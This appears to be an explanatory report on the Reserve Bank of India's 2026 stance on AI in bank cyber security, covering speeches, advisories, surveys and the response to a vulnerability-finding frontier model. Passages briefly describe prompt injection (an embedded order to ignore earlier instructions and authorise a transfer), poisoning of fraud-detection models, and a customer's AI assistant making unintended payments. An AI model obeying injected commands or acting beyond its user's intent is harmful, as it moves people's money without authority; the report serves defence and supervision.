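# The Reserve Bank of India's September 2026 bulletin on AI as a cyber risk and a defence for banks

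## What the September 2026 bulletin said, and the background to it

On Friday 25 September 2026 the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the country's central bank and bank supervisor, released the September issue of its monthly bulletin. In it, the RBI reportedly described artificial intelligence (AI) as both a tool for attacking banks and a means of defending them, and urged banks to keep human judgment involved.

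The wording, title and author of that item remain unconfirmed, as does any data behind it. Press coverage of the issue is little help. *Indian economy performing strongly despite external headwinds* (2026), a report by the news agency IANS, confirms the release date but does not mention AI. It covers the issue's article on the economy, including growth of 7.8 per cent in April to June and inflation of 4.8 per cent in August.

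It is not even clear whether the item is a staff article, a box inside one, or a reprinted speech. A speech is most likely, judging by recent issues. The June, July and August 2026 issues each had one article, on the state of the economy, and had one, two and six speeches respectively, according to the RBI's notices for those months. But this pattern is recent. The RBI's contents page for September 2025 lists seven articles and one speech.

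If the bulletin's AI item was a speech, it was probably a new one, because the RBI's August 2026 contents page shows that the bank had already printed its two main AI speeches of the summer that month. Deputy Governor Rohit Jain spoke on related subjects in September. Business Standard's *Good policy must balance innovation with accountability, resilience* (2026) reports that he called for accountability and resilience to grow along with innovation at the Global Fintech Fest on 9 September. Business Standard's *India's banking journey with technology has been one of considerable success* (2026), published the day the bulletin came out, gives his views on technology governance but doesn't mention AI. Nothing links either set of remarks to the bulletin's AI item.

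The three claims themselves (AI helps attackers, AI helps defenders, and people must stay involved in decisions) are better documented. The RBI's governor and his deputies had made all three in public speeches, which are on record, before the September issue appeared.

### What the bulletin is and whose views it carries

A typical issue of the bulletin contains the latest monetary policy statements, speeches by the governor and deputy governors, staff articles on the economy, and extensive statistics. These carry different degrees of authority. A monetary policy resolution records a decision by the RBI, and a speech carries the weight of the speaker's office. For the rest, according to a disclaimer in the imprint of the April 2026 issue, the RBI's Central Board takes no responsibility for the opinions in the bulletin, and responsibility for a signed article lies with its author.

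None of this binds a bank. When the RBI wants to compel something, it issues directions, which are formal instructions to named classes of institution. Its directions on responsible business conduct, for example, require lenders to give each borrower a short statement of the key facts of a loan. A bank that ignores a bulletin article breaks no such rule and could not be fined for it. Ignoring one altogether would still be rash, because the people who give the RBI's speeches also run its supervision, and a theme that recurs in speeches is a fair guide to what an inspector will ask about next.

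### The RBI's reach and the scale of digital banking

The firms that the RBI supervises, known as regulated entities, include banks, payment firms and non-banking financial companies (NBFCs), which lend or invest without a banking licence. They range from national banks with their own data scientists to small lenders that buy nearly all their technology from outside.

Indian banks have moved their business onto networks in stages. In the remarks Business Standard carried, Jain said the turning point was core banking software, which let customers reach their accounts from any location instead of depending on a branch. Internet and mobile banking built on that software, and then came the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), which moves money between bank accounts from a phone within seconds. UPI handled more than 240 billion transactions worth close to ₹314 trillion in the financial year 2025-26,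 according to Deputy Governor Shirish Chandra Murmu's *A Vision for Responsible AI, Resilient Banking* (2026). That is roughly 7,600 payments a second, averaging about ₹1,300 each.

Murmu gave the UPI figure to make a point about trust. He said that perhaps none of those payments involved a customer stopping to assess the institution behind it. A street vendor accepts a phone payment as readily as a large shop does. Fraudsters depend on the same lack of checking that makes these payments convenient.

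Bank supervisors long judged a bank by its capital, liquidity, loan quality and profit, but they have had to widen their view of what makes a bank sound. Writing in a personal capacity in June 2026, Deputy Governor Swaminathan J. said it was equally important how well a bank can withstand cyber threats that would stop its services, expose its data, enable fraud or disrupt payments (Swaminathan, in *The new cybersecurity imperative*). He also observed that banks are no longer self-contained. Their reliance on outside suppliers of software, cloud computing, security services or AI models is usually called third-party dependence, and it means that an attacker who cannot break into a bank directly may still break into one of its suppliers.

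### How AI enters an attack and a defence

An attack on a bank usually begins with reconnaissance, in which the attacker learns which systems the bank runs, who works there and which suppliers it uses. The attacker then needs a way in and a means of doing harm or taking money. AI can speed up every stage. KPMG's *RBI advisory on AI-accelerated cyber threats and related safeguards* (2026), a consultancy's summary of warnings the RBI sent out in the spring, lists quicker reconnaissance and discovery of flaws, automated malicious code and more convincing deception.

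These flaws, called vulnerabilities, are mistakes in software or its set-up that an attacker can use to get in or do harm. Traditionally, a skilled person has found them by reading code or probing a running system for cases the programmers overlooked. A frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, can do much of that reading. An AI agent, which carries out a series of actions by itself, can also try a flaw, look at the result, adjust and try again. A model can use the same skill with code to write malicious programs, or to rewrite old ones so that scanners looking for known samples miss them.

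Impersonation doesn't require a software flaw. A criminal persuades a customer or an employee that a message, voice or face belongs to someone they trust, and the victim makes the payment. Language models remove the clumsy wording that used to give such messages away, and they can write in as many languages as the criminal needs. Voice and video generators make fake calls more convincing too. The money then passes through mule accounts, which are bank accounts that criminals use to receive stolen funds and send them on. It often moves through several banks in quick succession, so each bank sees only one ordinary-looking transfer.

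Banks' oldest defensive use of AI is fraud detection. Conventional systems follow rules written by people, which might, for example, hold any large payment to a new recipient late at night. Criminals discover such rules by trial and error, then split the payment or wait until morning. A machine-learning model instead uses many past transactions to estimate how unusual a payment is for that combination of customer, device and recipient, and it can adjust its estimate as patterns change. Intrusion detectors work in much the same way on logins, file transfers and network traffic.

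Such a detector is more useful the lower its false alarm rate, which is the share of legitimate transactions or events that it wrongly flags. At Indian volumes, even a tiny share is a very large number. If one detector screened every UPI payment and wrongly flagged one legitimate payment in a thousand, it would hold up about 650,000 legitimate payments a day, and somebody would have to release them.

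Banks can also use AI to look for vulnerabilities in their own systems before attackers do. Attackers run the same search with the same models, so better models help both. But an attacker needs only one usable flaw, while the bank has to confirm each finding, write or obtain a fix, test that the fix breaks nothing, and install it on systems that have to keep running. If the flaw is in a supplier's product, the bank has to wait for the supplier to fix it.

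### What the RBI's leaders had already said

The RBI's September 2026 message followed earlier speeches on AI by its deputy governors. In September 2025, Deputy Governor M. Rajeshwar Rao welcomed AI in banking but wanted banks to adopt it in a measured way (Rao, 2025, *Balancing Innovation and Prudence*). *Benefits of AI should not overshadow prudent risk management* (Panda) reported him as saying that excitement about AI's benefits should not crowd out care about risk. The RBI printed that speech in its September 2025 bulletin, which is easy to confuse with the September 2026 issue. The October 2025 issue had a speech by another deputy governor, T. Rabi Sankar, on responsible AI and financial stability, according to the RBI's contents page.

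The RBI addressed the subject more often in 2026. Swaminathan spoke on AI in finance in April, and late that month the RBI issued two advisories on AI-accelerated cyber threats, which KPMG dates from 27 April. In an RBI survey in June, financial institutions ranked AI-enabled attacks as their most important near-term cyber challenge, according to Outlook Business' *AI-enabled cyber attacks emerge as most important near-term challenge*. Governor Sanjay Malhotra told bank chiefs in July to use AI and strengthen their cybersecurity, according to IANS's *RBI urges banks to use AI, strengthen cybersecurity* (2026). He and Murmu each gave a full speech on AI in August.

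The phrase "double-edged sword" comes from Swaminathan, who used it in April. Business Today's *RBI Deputy Governor Swaminathan calls for adequate safeguards, human accountability* (2026) reports that he was worried about how the financial sector adopts AI. Without safeguards, he said, it could "amplify existing weaknesses and create entirely new forms of harm". He was warning that banks could harm themselves, so the claim that criminals also use AI as a weapon needs evidence from other sources.

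On 11 August, Malhotra spoke at an annual conference of bankers in Mumbai (Malhotra (2026), in *Winning in the AI Era*). He devoted about half of his speech to the case for AI, chiefly in lending, service and cost, and stressed that the RBI sees AI as a capability to harness as well as a risk to contain. The last of his five reasons for adopting it was that "it is AI that can beat AI delivered fraud". He argued that fraud now moves at the speed of one computer calling another, and that rules-based systems lag behind because people write rules after they have seen a trick, while criminals adapt more often than the rules change. He concluded that only a model that keeps learning from transactions can catch the anomaly before the money has gone.

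The first half of that is hard to dispute, but the argument does not fully support the conclusion. A learning model also learns from past cases, and it may be slow to recognise a fraud unlike any of them. Malhotra offered no detection rates or loss figures, so his case for AI as a defence rests on reasoning about speed and still has to be tested against results from systems in use.

One of the seven risks he listed in the second half of the speech was that attackers will target the defensive AI itself. They might poison its data, for instance by adding examples that teach a model to treat fraud as normal. They might also manipulate the model directly, or design a transaction so that the detector fails to flag it. The more a bank relies on AI for its defence, he said, the more attractive a target that AI becomes. So defending with AI brings some new exposure along with its benefits, and would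 do so even if no attacker ever used AI.

Two more of Malhotra's risks, dependence on vendors and concentration among them, bear on the same point. Few Indian banks, and even fewer small ones, will build their own large models; most will buy from vendors. If many of them buy from the same few, a weakness in one shared model can affect many banks at once. Malhotra wanted banks' contracts to include the right to audit a vendor's system, a right to an explanation and a workable exit. Eight days later, Murmu argued similarly for limits on concentration and for credible alternatives. He also argued for pooling information, because a single bank has difficulty seeing a fraud that crosses several. The RBI's answer to that problem is MuleHunter.ai, a tool for finding mule accounts, together with a Digital Payments Intelligence Platform, which Malhotra still called "proposed" in August.

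The August speeches are most definite about human judgment. Malhotra called its erosion perhaps the most important of the seven risks. He said that responsibility rests with the bank, and that "the model decided" is not an acceptable answer to a customer, an auditor or the RBI. He wanted people to be able to explain a system's decision, intervene and override it, as "a design principle, not an afterthought".

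Murmu said that for such oversight to be real, the people responsible must understand the basis of a decision and have the authority to change it. They must also be involved early enough, because a review after the material choices have been made cannot undo them or the harm. This fits the usual meaning of a human in the loop, where a person must approve a machine's decision, or can stop it, before it takes effect.

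But Murmu also set out a looser arrangement. "A machine may reach the decision; a person must own it," he said, and when a bank declines a loan or restricts an account, the customer must be able to reach someone with the authority to review the decision. Such an appeal is worth having, but it comes after the machine has acted. It may be enough for a customer whose account a fraud detector has frozen by mistake, but it probably comes too late for one whose savings the detector has just allowed to be transferred to a mule account.

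The volume of payments forces some such compromise, because nobody can approve 7,600 transfers a second. People can set the thresholds, examine the small share of payments that a model holds back, and switch the model off when it goes wrong, but the model still makes the great majority of decisions. Even when a payment does reach a person, automation bias may lead them to accept the model's output when they should question it. Murmu seemed aware of this and asked for staff capable of "challenging models rather than simply trusting them", though he said less about how a bank would know whether it had such staff.

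Malhotra closed by urging banks to treat five things as immediate priorities. They should keep an inventory of every AI system they run, including those inside vendors' products, and have their boards approve policies that make someone accountable for outcomes. They should be able to explain decisions that materially affect a customer. They should attack and stress-test their own AI systems before putting them into service and at intervals afterwards. They should preserve human oversight wherever an AI system's error could do material harm to a customer or to financial stability. The word "material" is deliberately open to judgment. Malhotra described the RBI's approach as based on principles and proportionate to a bank's size and use of AI, and the guidelines on model risk that he cited in support were still a draft.

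## What the Reserve Bank has told banks to do about AI and cyber risk

Malhotra offered his five priorities as advice at a conference. The RBI had already made more detailed written demands of banks, though it seldom issued them as binding directions.

On 31 July 2026, the RBI issued binding rules to urban co-operative banks, which are mostly small lenders owned by their members. The Reserve Bank of India's *Urban Co-operative Banks* (2026) cites the sections of the Banking Regulation Act that give the RBI its power, and it took effect at once. It uses "shall" for almost every duty and "may" where the RBI means to leave a choice. For example, a co-operative bank must track the patches, or software corrections, on its servers and keep remote desktop access switched off unless an authorised officer approves its use.

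Commercial banks have binding rules on cyber security too, including a 2016 framework and 2023 directions on technology governance and outsourcing, but these cover AI only implicitly. The RBI has addressed AI explicitly with commercial banks mostly through recommendations, advisories and requests made in meetings.

### The committee report of August 2025

The RBI announced a committee on responsible AI in finance in December 2024 and published its report in August 2025. Pushpak Bhattacharyya of the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay chaired the committee, and the other seven members included an HDFC Bank executive, a Microsoft security researcher, a lawyer and an RBI official. They called their framework FREE-AI, short for Framework for Responsible and Ethical Enablement of Artificial Intelligence. In its press release, *Report of the Committee to develop a Framework*, the RBI attributes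 the 26 recommendations to the committee. Publishing them did not make them rules, and the committee addressed several of them to the RBI.

The phrase "double-edged sword" had appeared before Swaminathan's April speech, at the head of the cyber security passage in the committee's report, Reserve Bank of India (2025). Swaminathan was worried about banks harming themselves, whereas the committee meant that AI can be used for both attack and defence, as the bulletin reportedly did. The committee offered little evidence for either use. For example, it mentioned a sharp rise in AI-written phishing during 2024 without giving a figure.

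Under the committee's recommendation on cyber security, banks "must" identify the security risks that their own use of AI creates and strengthen their systems against them, and "may also" use AI tools for defence. The wording on defence is mild, given that the committee argued elsewhere in the report that AI is often the only effective answer to criminals who use it.

The committee proposed sorting AI systems by risk. Its indicative list puts a document summariser in the low class, a fraud detector in the middle, and a system that moves customers' money by itself at the top. It wanted human oversight for the middle and top classes, with exceptions for routine tasks, and would hold the bank liable for whatever an autonomous system does. It also suggested that people regularly check a sample of a model's decisions, perhaps 1 per cent, to catch any decline in performance that hasn't triggered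 an alert. One per cent of all UPI payments would be about 6.5 million checks a day, so banks would need a far smaller or carefully chosen sample for payments.

The committee also wanted banks to attack their own medium-risk and high-risk AI systems at least every six months, a practice called red teaming. It asked the RBI to tolerate a bank's first or one-off failure if the bank had followed the safety procedures and reported the incident promptly, though the bank would still have to compensate customers for losses. This approach is modelled on aviation, where people report near misses more readily if they don't expect punishment. Leniency takes away some of supervisors' power to deter carelessness, which is presumably why the committee excluded repeat offenders and gross negligence.

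In August 2025, the committee marked only five of its 26 recommendations as short-term, and those on cyber security, red teaming and human oversight were not among them.

### The government's reaction to Mythos

The issue became urgent when the American AI company Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April 2026. The model can both find and exploit software vulnerabilities, and Anthropic offered early access to selected organisations instead of releasing it to the public. Finance Minister Nirmala Sitharaman called in the heads of India's commercial banks on 23 April. Officials from the RBI, the payments body NPCI and the government's cyber-security agency, CERT-In, also attended, according to Asianet Newsable's *AI threats* (2026).

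Sitharaman told the bankers that the threat was unprecedented. According to News On AIR's *Finance Minister Nirmala Sitharaman, IT Minister Ashwini Vaishnaw chair meeting* (2026), she "directed" them to engage the best security professionals available and "advised" them to report any suspicious activity immediately. She also wanted banks and CERT-In to share threat intelligence in real time, and asked the Indian Banks' Association to organise a joint response. Neither account of the meeting mentions a legal power or a deadline. These were political instructions, though a bank chief would be unlikely to ignore a finance minister, particularly at a state-owned bank.

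They were also precautionary. Sitharaman described Mythos as something "about which not much is known", as Outlook Business' *Sitharaman flags Mythos AI cyber threat, directs banks to boost defences* reported. She said the IT ministry was talking to technology companies and foreign governments to find out more, and that the chairman of State Bank of India, the country's largest lender, would lead the bankers' effort. Her alarm is good evidence of how seriously the government took the model, but it isn't independent evidence of what the model can do, since the government was relying on what Anthropic and others had told it.

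On 26 April CERT-In issued a "high-severity" advisory on frontier models. According to Zee Business' *CERT-In flags 'high-severity' AI cyber risks amid Claude Mythos concerns* (2026), CERT-In warned that such models can find flaws, write code to exploit them and run multi-stage attacks with little human help. The RBI issued its own advisory the next day.

### The advisory on AI-accelerated threats

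On 27 April, the RBI's Department of Supervision sent the advisory to all commercial banks, including small finance banks and payments banks. Non-bank payment operators received their version on 1 June. KPMG's list of recipients does not include non-banking financial companies (NBFCs).

The RBI does not appear to have published the advisory, so KPMG's clause-by-clause summary is the best available guide to it. KPMG sells help with compliance, so it has some interest in making the work look extensive. Its summary puts each safeguard under the heading "What is Required?", even though the document is only an advisory, and does not keep the original wording that would let readers tell what the RBI firmly expects from what it suggests.

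Faster patching most directly addresses the fear about Mythos. Once a software maker releases a patch, an attacker can compare the old and new versions, find the flaw and attack anyone who has not yet installed the patch. AI speeds up that work, so a bank that used to have weeks to install a patch may have days. The RBI therefore wants banks to assess and patch critical systems and those exposed to the internet more quickly. Because a bank can only patch software it knows it has, the RBI also wants an up-to-date inventory, a map of which systems depend on which, and a list of the components inside each program. If a bank decides to leave a flaw open temporarily, someone must approve the exception and track it.

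KPMG gives no number of days for any of this. Patching also doesn't protect against flaws that the software's maker has not yet discovered, so a bank has to rely on limiting what an intruder can do once inside. Mythos's ability to find such flaws is a particular concern, according to Outlook Business.

That is the purpose of the clause on architecture, where the RBI asks banks to "assume breach", meaning to design their systems as if an attacker were already in. The standard technique is network segmentation. The bank divides its network into zones with guarded crossings between them, so that someone who takes over a computer in a branch cannot go straight on to the payment system. KPMG does not use the word, but it names sideways movement through the network as the danger. (The RBI orders co-operative banks outright to segregate the networks of their critical systems.)

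The same clause includes "zero trust", which means checking every request for access, even one from inside the bank, instead of trusting whoever has already logged in. A stolen password then gives a thief less access, because the system may also check which device the request comes from and whether the employee needs that file. Zero trust offers weaker protection when the stolen credentials carry permission to move money.

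Both halves of the advisory cover suppliers. It says banks should control the open-source and bought-in components in their software, since any of them could let an attacker in. Banks should also assess outside AI services before relying on them, and add their own safeguards where the supplier's are inadequate. The dangers KPMG lists here are that a supplier could misuse sensitive data and that a contract could lack the audit and exit rights Malhotra later called for. A small bank may struggle to get such terms from a large AI company.

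To deal with intruders who get past all other defences, the RBI wants banks to monitor continuously for the patterns of AI-assisted attacks, regularly retune their detectors with new intelligence, and rewrite response plans for attacks that unfold faster than the old plans allowed for. It also wants banks to rehearse those plans in drills and simulated breaches. In a separate clause on impersonation by cloned voices, fake video and well-written phishing, it calls for stronger controls and practice for staff.

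KPMG's summary does not mention any duty to use AI for detection. The clause on AI tools in security work lets staff use them only through approved arrangements, so that nobody pastes customer records or details of the bank's defences into a public chatbot. Taken with the committee's "may also", this means that banks are permitted to use AI as a defence, with conditions. The Reserve Bank had not turned Malhotra's claim that only AI can beat AI-delivered fraud into a requirement.

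The second half of the advisory, thirteen clauses long, covers the AI that banks run themselves. Much of it is routine IT management, such as naming an owner for each system, keeping logs and controlling changes. Under the clauses specific to AI, banks should guard against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides a command in text that a language model will read. In 2025 the committee gave the example of a routine-looking query that contained an order to ignore earlier instructions and authorise a transfer. Banks should also check a model's output before using it in live systems and ensure that a person can override customer-facing AI.

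Under the clause on AI agents in the RBI's advisory, banks should treat an agent with access to their systems as a non-human privileged user. The agent gets only the access its task needs and must stop at set points for human approval before it acts, and the bank logs everything it does. The clause covers only agents that the bank itself has let in, so these approval gates would not help with a case Swaminathan raised in a speech reported on 7 December in IANS's *Protect customers in era of agentic AI, RBI Dy Governor urges banks* (2026). In that case, a customer's own AI assistant logs in with the customer's genuine credentials and makes a payment the customer never intended. Swaminathan asked how a bank's monitoring could tell the difference.

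### From informal notes to proof of compliance

In the weeks after the advisory, the RBI met the largest banks and then another 10 to 15, and asked them for a page or two on how they were securing their AI. Bankers quoted in The Mainstream's *RBI reviews AI cyber risks with banks amid rising security concerns* said the RBI had not yet asked for a formal report, and that banks were using AI cautiously, mainly for multilingual chatbots, customer support and compliance work.

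India's insurance regulator, IRDAI, moved faster than the RBI. According to The Mainstream, it directed insurers' security chiefs to review their defences against frontier AI immediately and to report by 22 May on the measures they were putting in place. The RBI was still collecting short notes at that stage. It later made a formal request to banks' boards of directors, a level above security chiefs, for a plan as well as an account of existing measures. The markets regulator, SEBI, was tightening its rules in the same period, with incident reporting and "kill switches" among the themes, according to Vajiram & Ravi's *AI and Financial Cybersecurity* (2026), a digest for civil-service exam candidates.

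In June, the RBI formally directed banks and other regulated entities to complete a board-approved gap assessment, and to submit a dated plan of action by the end of the month, according to Outlook Business, which cited a report in Business Standard. A gap assessment compares a bank's controls with those it should have and records what is missing. Because the board must approve the assessment, directors cannot later claim they were unaware of a weakness it identified. The RBI may not be able to punish a bank for disregarding advice, but its inspectors can ask why the bank missed a deadline in its own plan.

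The method's weakness is that each bank assesses itself. If a bank has security gaps because its security staff are poor, those staff are likely to overlook some of them. A month is also a short time to examine every system in a large bank.

On 5 June Swaminathan said the RBI was fully prepared for both conventional and AI-related threats, according to Free Press Journal's *RBI Says It is Prepared for Cybersecurity Threats from Mythos AI*. Anthropic had by then extended Mythos to more than 15 further countries, including India, through selected companies. Swaminathan said the RBI was waiting to learn who would take part, and would then decide with the government how to use the model. In July the government was also preparing a national cyber-security strategy for finance, with more than 50 recommendations and common standards for reporting incidents (Free Press Journal's *India Plans National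 Cybersecurity Strategy For Finance Sector With AI Risk Focus*).

By October, after a run of hacks on Indian lenders, the RBI had held a series of meetings at which it asked banks for proof that they complied with existing rules and for details of how prepared they were for AI-related risks. *RBI tightens cyber checks on lenders after spate of hacks* (2026), a Reuters story published by VCCircle on 30 October, attributes this to three unnamed people. The RBI did not immediately comment. It also told banks to look for weaknesses in their application programming interfaces (APIs), the software links through which outside lenders and fintech firms send them instructions. One of the three people, a consultant to large banks, said the RBI was pressing banks because they had been slow to carry out existing directives.

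The demand covered existing rules and preparedness for AI. The existing rules include binding directions, so a bank that cannot prove it follows them has a legal problem. On AI preparedness, where the RBI has still largely given advice, it was asking for information. Reuters mentions no penalties, and no fine or formal order for neglecting the AI advisory is publicly known. The RBI may still have acted privately, because supervisors do much of their work through confidential letters and inspections.

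These documents also don't show whether the measures work. Proof of compliance shows only that a bank has an inventory, a patching policy and a calendar of drills. To learn whether those reduce harm, the RBI would need to know how long serious flaws go unfixed at each bank, how far hired testers get when they attack, and whether banks that complied early lost less than the rest. It may well have some of this information. The October hacks don't test the advisory either, because the thefts that Reuters describes hit two NBFCs, which do not appear among the advisory's recipients, and, if the consultant is right, many banks had yet to put the safeguards in place.

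### How banks have responded

The most visible response has been a search for cybersecurity staff. In November, RBI auditors were routinely asking firms whether they had a chief information security officer, the executive responsible for a company's cyber defences. Industry executives expected more hiring as a result, according to Business Standard's *AI risks, Reserve Bank of India nudge spur a cybersecurity talent rush* (2026), but the article does not report how many posts have been filled. An executive at a payment firm said the auditors were also asking whether companies could develop their own AI to defend against AI-led attacks. If other firms are hearing the same question, the RBI has started to push in person for something that its advisory, on KPMG's reading, only allows.

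State Bank of India was advertising six senior posts in AI, data and analytics at the time. The best paid, chief AI officer, offered up to ₹1.6 crore (₹16 million) a year. One post covered AI governance and compliance, but none was for a security chief. Business Standard takes the advertisements as a sign of demand for expertise in technology and risk, though they are weak evidence of a rush to hire security staff.

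Smaller firms find it harder to hire a security chief. A senior banker told the newspaper that India has too few experienced security chiefs for the hundreds of banks and NBFCs that need one, and that those available must also be willing to work for a small employer. Sanjay Lohiya, the finance ministry's top official for financial services, called on 20 November for banks, NBFCs and insurers to collaborate more on cyber security (Business Standard's *DFS Secy urges banks, NBFCs to collaborate on cyber security* (2026)). The RBI has already made some allowance for co-operative banks. Its July directions sort them into four levels by how digital and connected they are. The section on security chiefs applies only from the second level up, where the RBI will accept an "equivalent official".

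## Surveys of how prepared Indian banks are

The RBI also surveyed banks on how ready they are and published the results on 30 June 2026 in its half-yearly Financial Stability Report. According to the Reserve Bank of India's press release, *RBI releases the Financial Stability Report, June 2026* (2026), the report reflects the collective assessment of a sub-committee of the Financial Stability and Development Council, which brings the country's financial regulators together. The press release's highlights cover bank capital, stress tests and insurers but not cyber risk. The survey results are in a box in the report's first chapter, the Reserve Bank of India's *Macrofinancial Risks* (2026).

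### The cyber survey of June 2026

The RBI surveyed 33 scheduled commercial banks (those listed in the RBI Act) and 10 non-bank lenders (NBFCs) from its "Upper Layer", the class for those that matter most to the financial system. It asked about their exposure, spending, staff, suppliers, ageing systems and readiness for AI-enabled attacks.

| What the institutions reported | Share of respondents |
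|---|---|
| More than three-quarters of customer transactions are digital | 79% |
| Current cyber risk is very low to moderate | 98% |
| Cyber risk rose moderately or significantly over the year | nearly one-third |
| Security work depends partly or substantially on outside vendors | 93% |
| Critical applications depend moderately to very highly on outside technology providers | three-quarters |
| Critical services have little or no exposure to outdated systems | 93% |
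| IT spending was below 5% of revenue in 2025-26 | 81% |
| IT and security staff grew between March 2025 and March 2026 | 67% |
| Security's share of IT spending rose over three financial years | 71% |
| Geopolitical uncertainty has made cyberattacks more likely | 42% |

With 43 respondents, each institution accounts for more than two percentage points, and 98 per cent means all but one. No whole number out of 43 gives 71 per cent, so at least one institution seems to have skipped that question. The figure of about 79 per cent in the first row is a share of institutions, but Outlook Money's *AI-Enabled Cyber Threats Seen As Biggest Risk In The Next 12 Months* (2026) reports it as the share of customer transactions that are digital.

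The respondents ranked AI-enabled threats as the top cyber risk for the next 12 months, followed by dependence on third parties. In the survey box, the RBI calls AI the "leading perceived risk", which is more cautious than the "most important near-term challenge" that Outlook Business quoted.

The institutions also graded their own readiness for these threats. Most chose "Developing" or "Intermediate", and fewer chose "Mature". The RBI does not give the criteria for "Mature" in the box, so two banks with the same defences could have graded themselves differently.

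Some 98 per cent of institutions rated their cyber risk as moderate at worst, while most said that they were still preparing for AI, the threat that respondents ranked first. These answers are compatible because a bank can rank AI first among risks that it thinks it can manage, and because the ranking looks a year ahead while the rating describes the present. About two-thirds of respondents did not report even a moderate rise in cyber risk over the previous year, which suggests that they expected trouble from AI more than they had experienced it.

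Timing may also have influenced the ranking. The RBI gives no dates for the survey, but its questions on staffing and service disruption cover the period up to the end of March 2026, so the institutions probably answered between April and June. The government and the RBI were warning them about frontier models at that time, which gave banks good reason to rank AI first regardless of what they had seen on their own networks.

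### Declared strengths and weaknesses

The RBI concluded that the institutions had robust practices for testing critical systems, both by scanning them for known flaws (vulnerability assessment) and by trying to break in as an attacker would (penetration testing). It also judged that they had become better at reporting serious incidents to regulators and to their own boards. The two main weaknesses it names are staff awareness and forensic preparedness. It gives no percentages for any of these findings.

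Weak staff awareness leaves a bank more exposed to impersonation. Forensic preparedness means keeping logs and other evidence so that investigators can reconstruct a break-in. Without it, a bank may stop an attack but never learn how the intruder got in or whether AI was involved. The RBI wants better forensics partly to strengthen incident response. The institutions said that critical customer services had suffered little disruption in 2025-26 and that they had largely contained incidents within 24 hours. These answers are reassuring about outages but less so about theft, because thieves can move stolen money within minutes.

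The survey answers on outdated technology are encouraging but limited. They cover systems that the maker no longer supports, that are awaiting a major upgrade, or that can no longer receive security patches. But the April advisory was mainly about speed. A bank may still take weeks to install a patch on a system that can receive one, and the RBI published no survey results on how long that takes.

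The spending figures are also hard to judge. The RBI cautioned that the ratio of IT spending to revenue varies with a bank's business model, how much technology its parent group provides, and the timing of large purchases. It suggested using international benchmarks but did not name any.

Reliance on outside suppliers makes nearly every other survey answer harder to interpret. The 93 per cent of institutions that depend on vendors use them for tasks such as monitoring networks for attacks, securing cloud systems, gathering threat intelligence and responding to incidents. Only about three of the 43 institutions do all such work themselves. Vendors also carry out vulnerability assessment, the area where the RBI found banks strongest, so some of that strength belongs to contractors. A specialist firm may do the job better than a small in-house team, but a bank may not know enough about its suppliers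 to describe its own defences accurately. Rao warned in September 2025 that the layers of cloud platforms, AI vendors and data aggregators behind a bank are so complex and opaque that risks can build up unnoticed and then spread from one institution to others.

### How much AI the banks use themselves

The RBI has also surveyed institutions about their own use of AI. The results range from about a fifth to more than three-quarters, depending on who answered and what the RBI asked.

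The highest figure comes from Rao, who said that more than three-quarters of banks in surveys from 2023 and 2024 had AI-powered chatbots for customer service. He gave no sample sizes, but the RBI's samples in this period could be small and uneven. In a general survey on digital technology, published in the RBI's *Report on Currency and Finance* (2024), 25 banks and 57 NBFCs answered one question, and the numbers differed for other questions.

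In October 2024 the Reserve Bank of India (RBI) asked the institutions it regulates about generative AI, which produces text, images or code. The RBI reported in its annual review of banking that 45 per cent were using it, for tasks such as assisting employees and summarising documents, and that the other 55 per cent were considering it. Nine in ten preferred not to use it for critical applications such as core banking and payments. The RBI did not say how many institutions had responded.

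Two broader surveys followed in early 2025, and the FREE-AI committee drew on both. In the larger one, which ran from February to May, the Reserve Bank of India questioned 612 banks, NBFCs and other supervised institutions and found that 127, or 20.8 per cent, were using or developing AI. Small institutions account for the low figure. None of the urban co-operative banks in the smallest class used AI, and fewer than 10 per cent did in the next two classes. Among the 171 NBFCs, the share was 27 per cent. Larger banks used more AI, but much of it was simple rule-based models that do not learn from data and that a stricter definition of AI would exclude.

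The smaller survey covered 76 banks, NBFCs, fintech firms and technology companies between January and May 2025. Of these, 67 per cent were exploring at least one use of generative AI. This doesn't show growth from the 45 per cent of the previous October, because exploring is a looser test than using and the respondents differed. RBI staff spoke to technology and data chiefs at 55 of the 76 and learned that most projects were limited experiments, such as internal chatbots.

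The 612 institutions reported 583 AI applications, live or in development. Only 10.6 per cent of them (about 62) were for cyber security, and most of those were bought from vendors. Customer support was the largest category, at 15.6 per cent. The survey may have counted some fraud detectors under other headings, but AI for cyber defence was still rare in early 2025. If Malhotra is right that only AI can beat AI-delivered fraud, many institutions were not yet ready to counter it.

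Few institutions had strong controls over their AI either. Of the 127, 28 per cent relied on a human in the loop, 18 per cent kept audit logs, 14 per cent monitored performance in real time, and 21 per cent watched for drift, a model's gradual loss of accuracy as conditions diverge from its training data. Some were still building their systems and may not have needed all of these controls yet.

Even so, the 28 per cent is surprisingly low compared with the October 2024 survey, in which most institutions said they kept people continuously involved when using generative AI. The two surveys covered different institutions and different kinds of AI, which may explain part of the gap. A bank can also endorse human oversight as a general approach more easily than it can report a specific mechanism for it.

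The RBI does not appear to have repeated its survey of 612 institutions, so there is no good measure of how far adoption has risen since. In spring 2026 bankers still described their use of AI as cautious. Governance has probably changed more than adoption. In 2025 only a third of respondents, mainly large banks, had any board-level framework for overseeing AI. A year later the RBI wanted boards to approve the June gap assessments. According to *RBI AI cybersecurity guidelines* (Anshu, 2026), these were to include adversarial testing with AI. Unlike a questionnaire, such tests could reveal weaknesses that a bank does not know it has.

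### How far to trust the answers

Surveys like these are a reasonable guide to what worries banks and to the practices they say they follow. They cannot establish how often criminals use AI against banks, because questions about perceived risk record what banks expect, and victims of phishing rarely know whether AI wrote the message. They also cannot measure how good a bank's controls are. For example, two banks may both report yearly penetration tests, though one uses a skilled team with few restrictions and the other uses a contractor who runs a standard scan.

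Daily Excelsior's *Financial Institutions Report Over 10,000 Cases Of Fraud Involving Rs 48,000 Cr* (2026), drawing on the RBI's annual report, gives 10,114 reported fraud cases in 2025-26, down from 23,722 the year before. The amount involved rose from ₹328 billion to ₹480 billion. Loans overtook cards and digital payments as the largest category. These categories describe the banking product, so they don't show how many of the frauds involved AI.

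The institutions were also answering their own supervisor, and nobody seems to have measured how much this distorts the RBI's surveys. Where a binding rule exists, banks have a clear incentive to give favourable answers, because a bank that admits to poor testing or late incident reports may be admitting to breaking the rule. Testing and incident reporting are among the areas where the June results look best. A bank risked less by describing its readiness for AI threats as "Developing", since most of the others said much the same and the RBI had issued only advice. The 2025 survey fits this pattern, as institutions freely told the RBI that they lacked audit logs and monitoring for their AI when no AI-specific rule required either.

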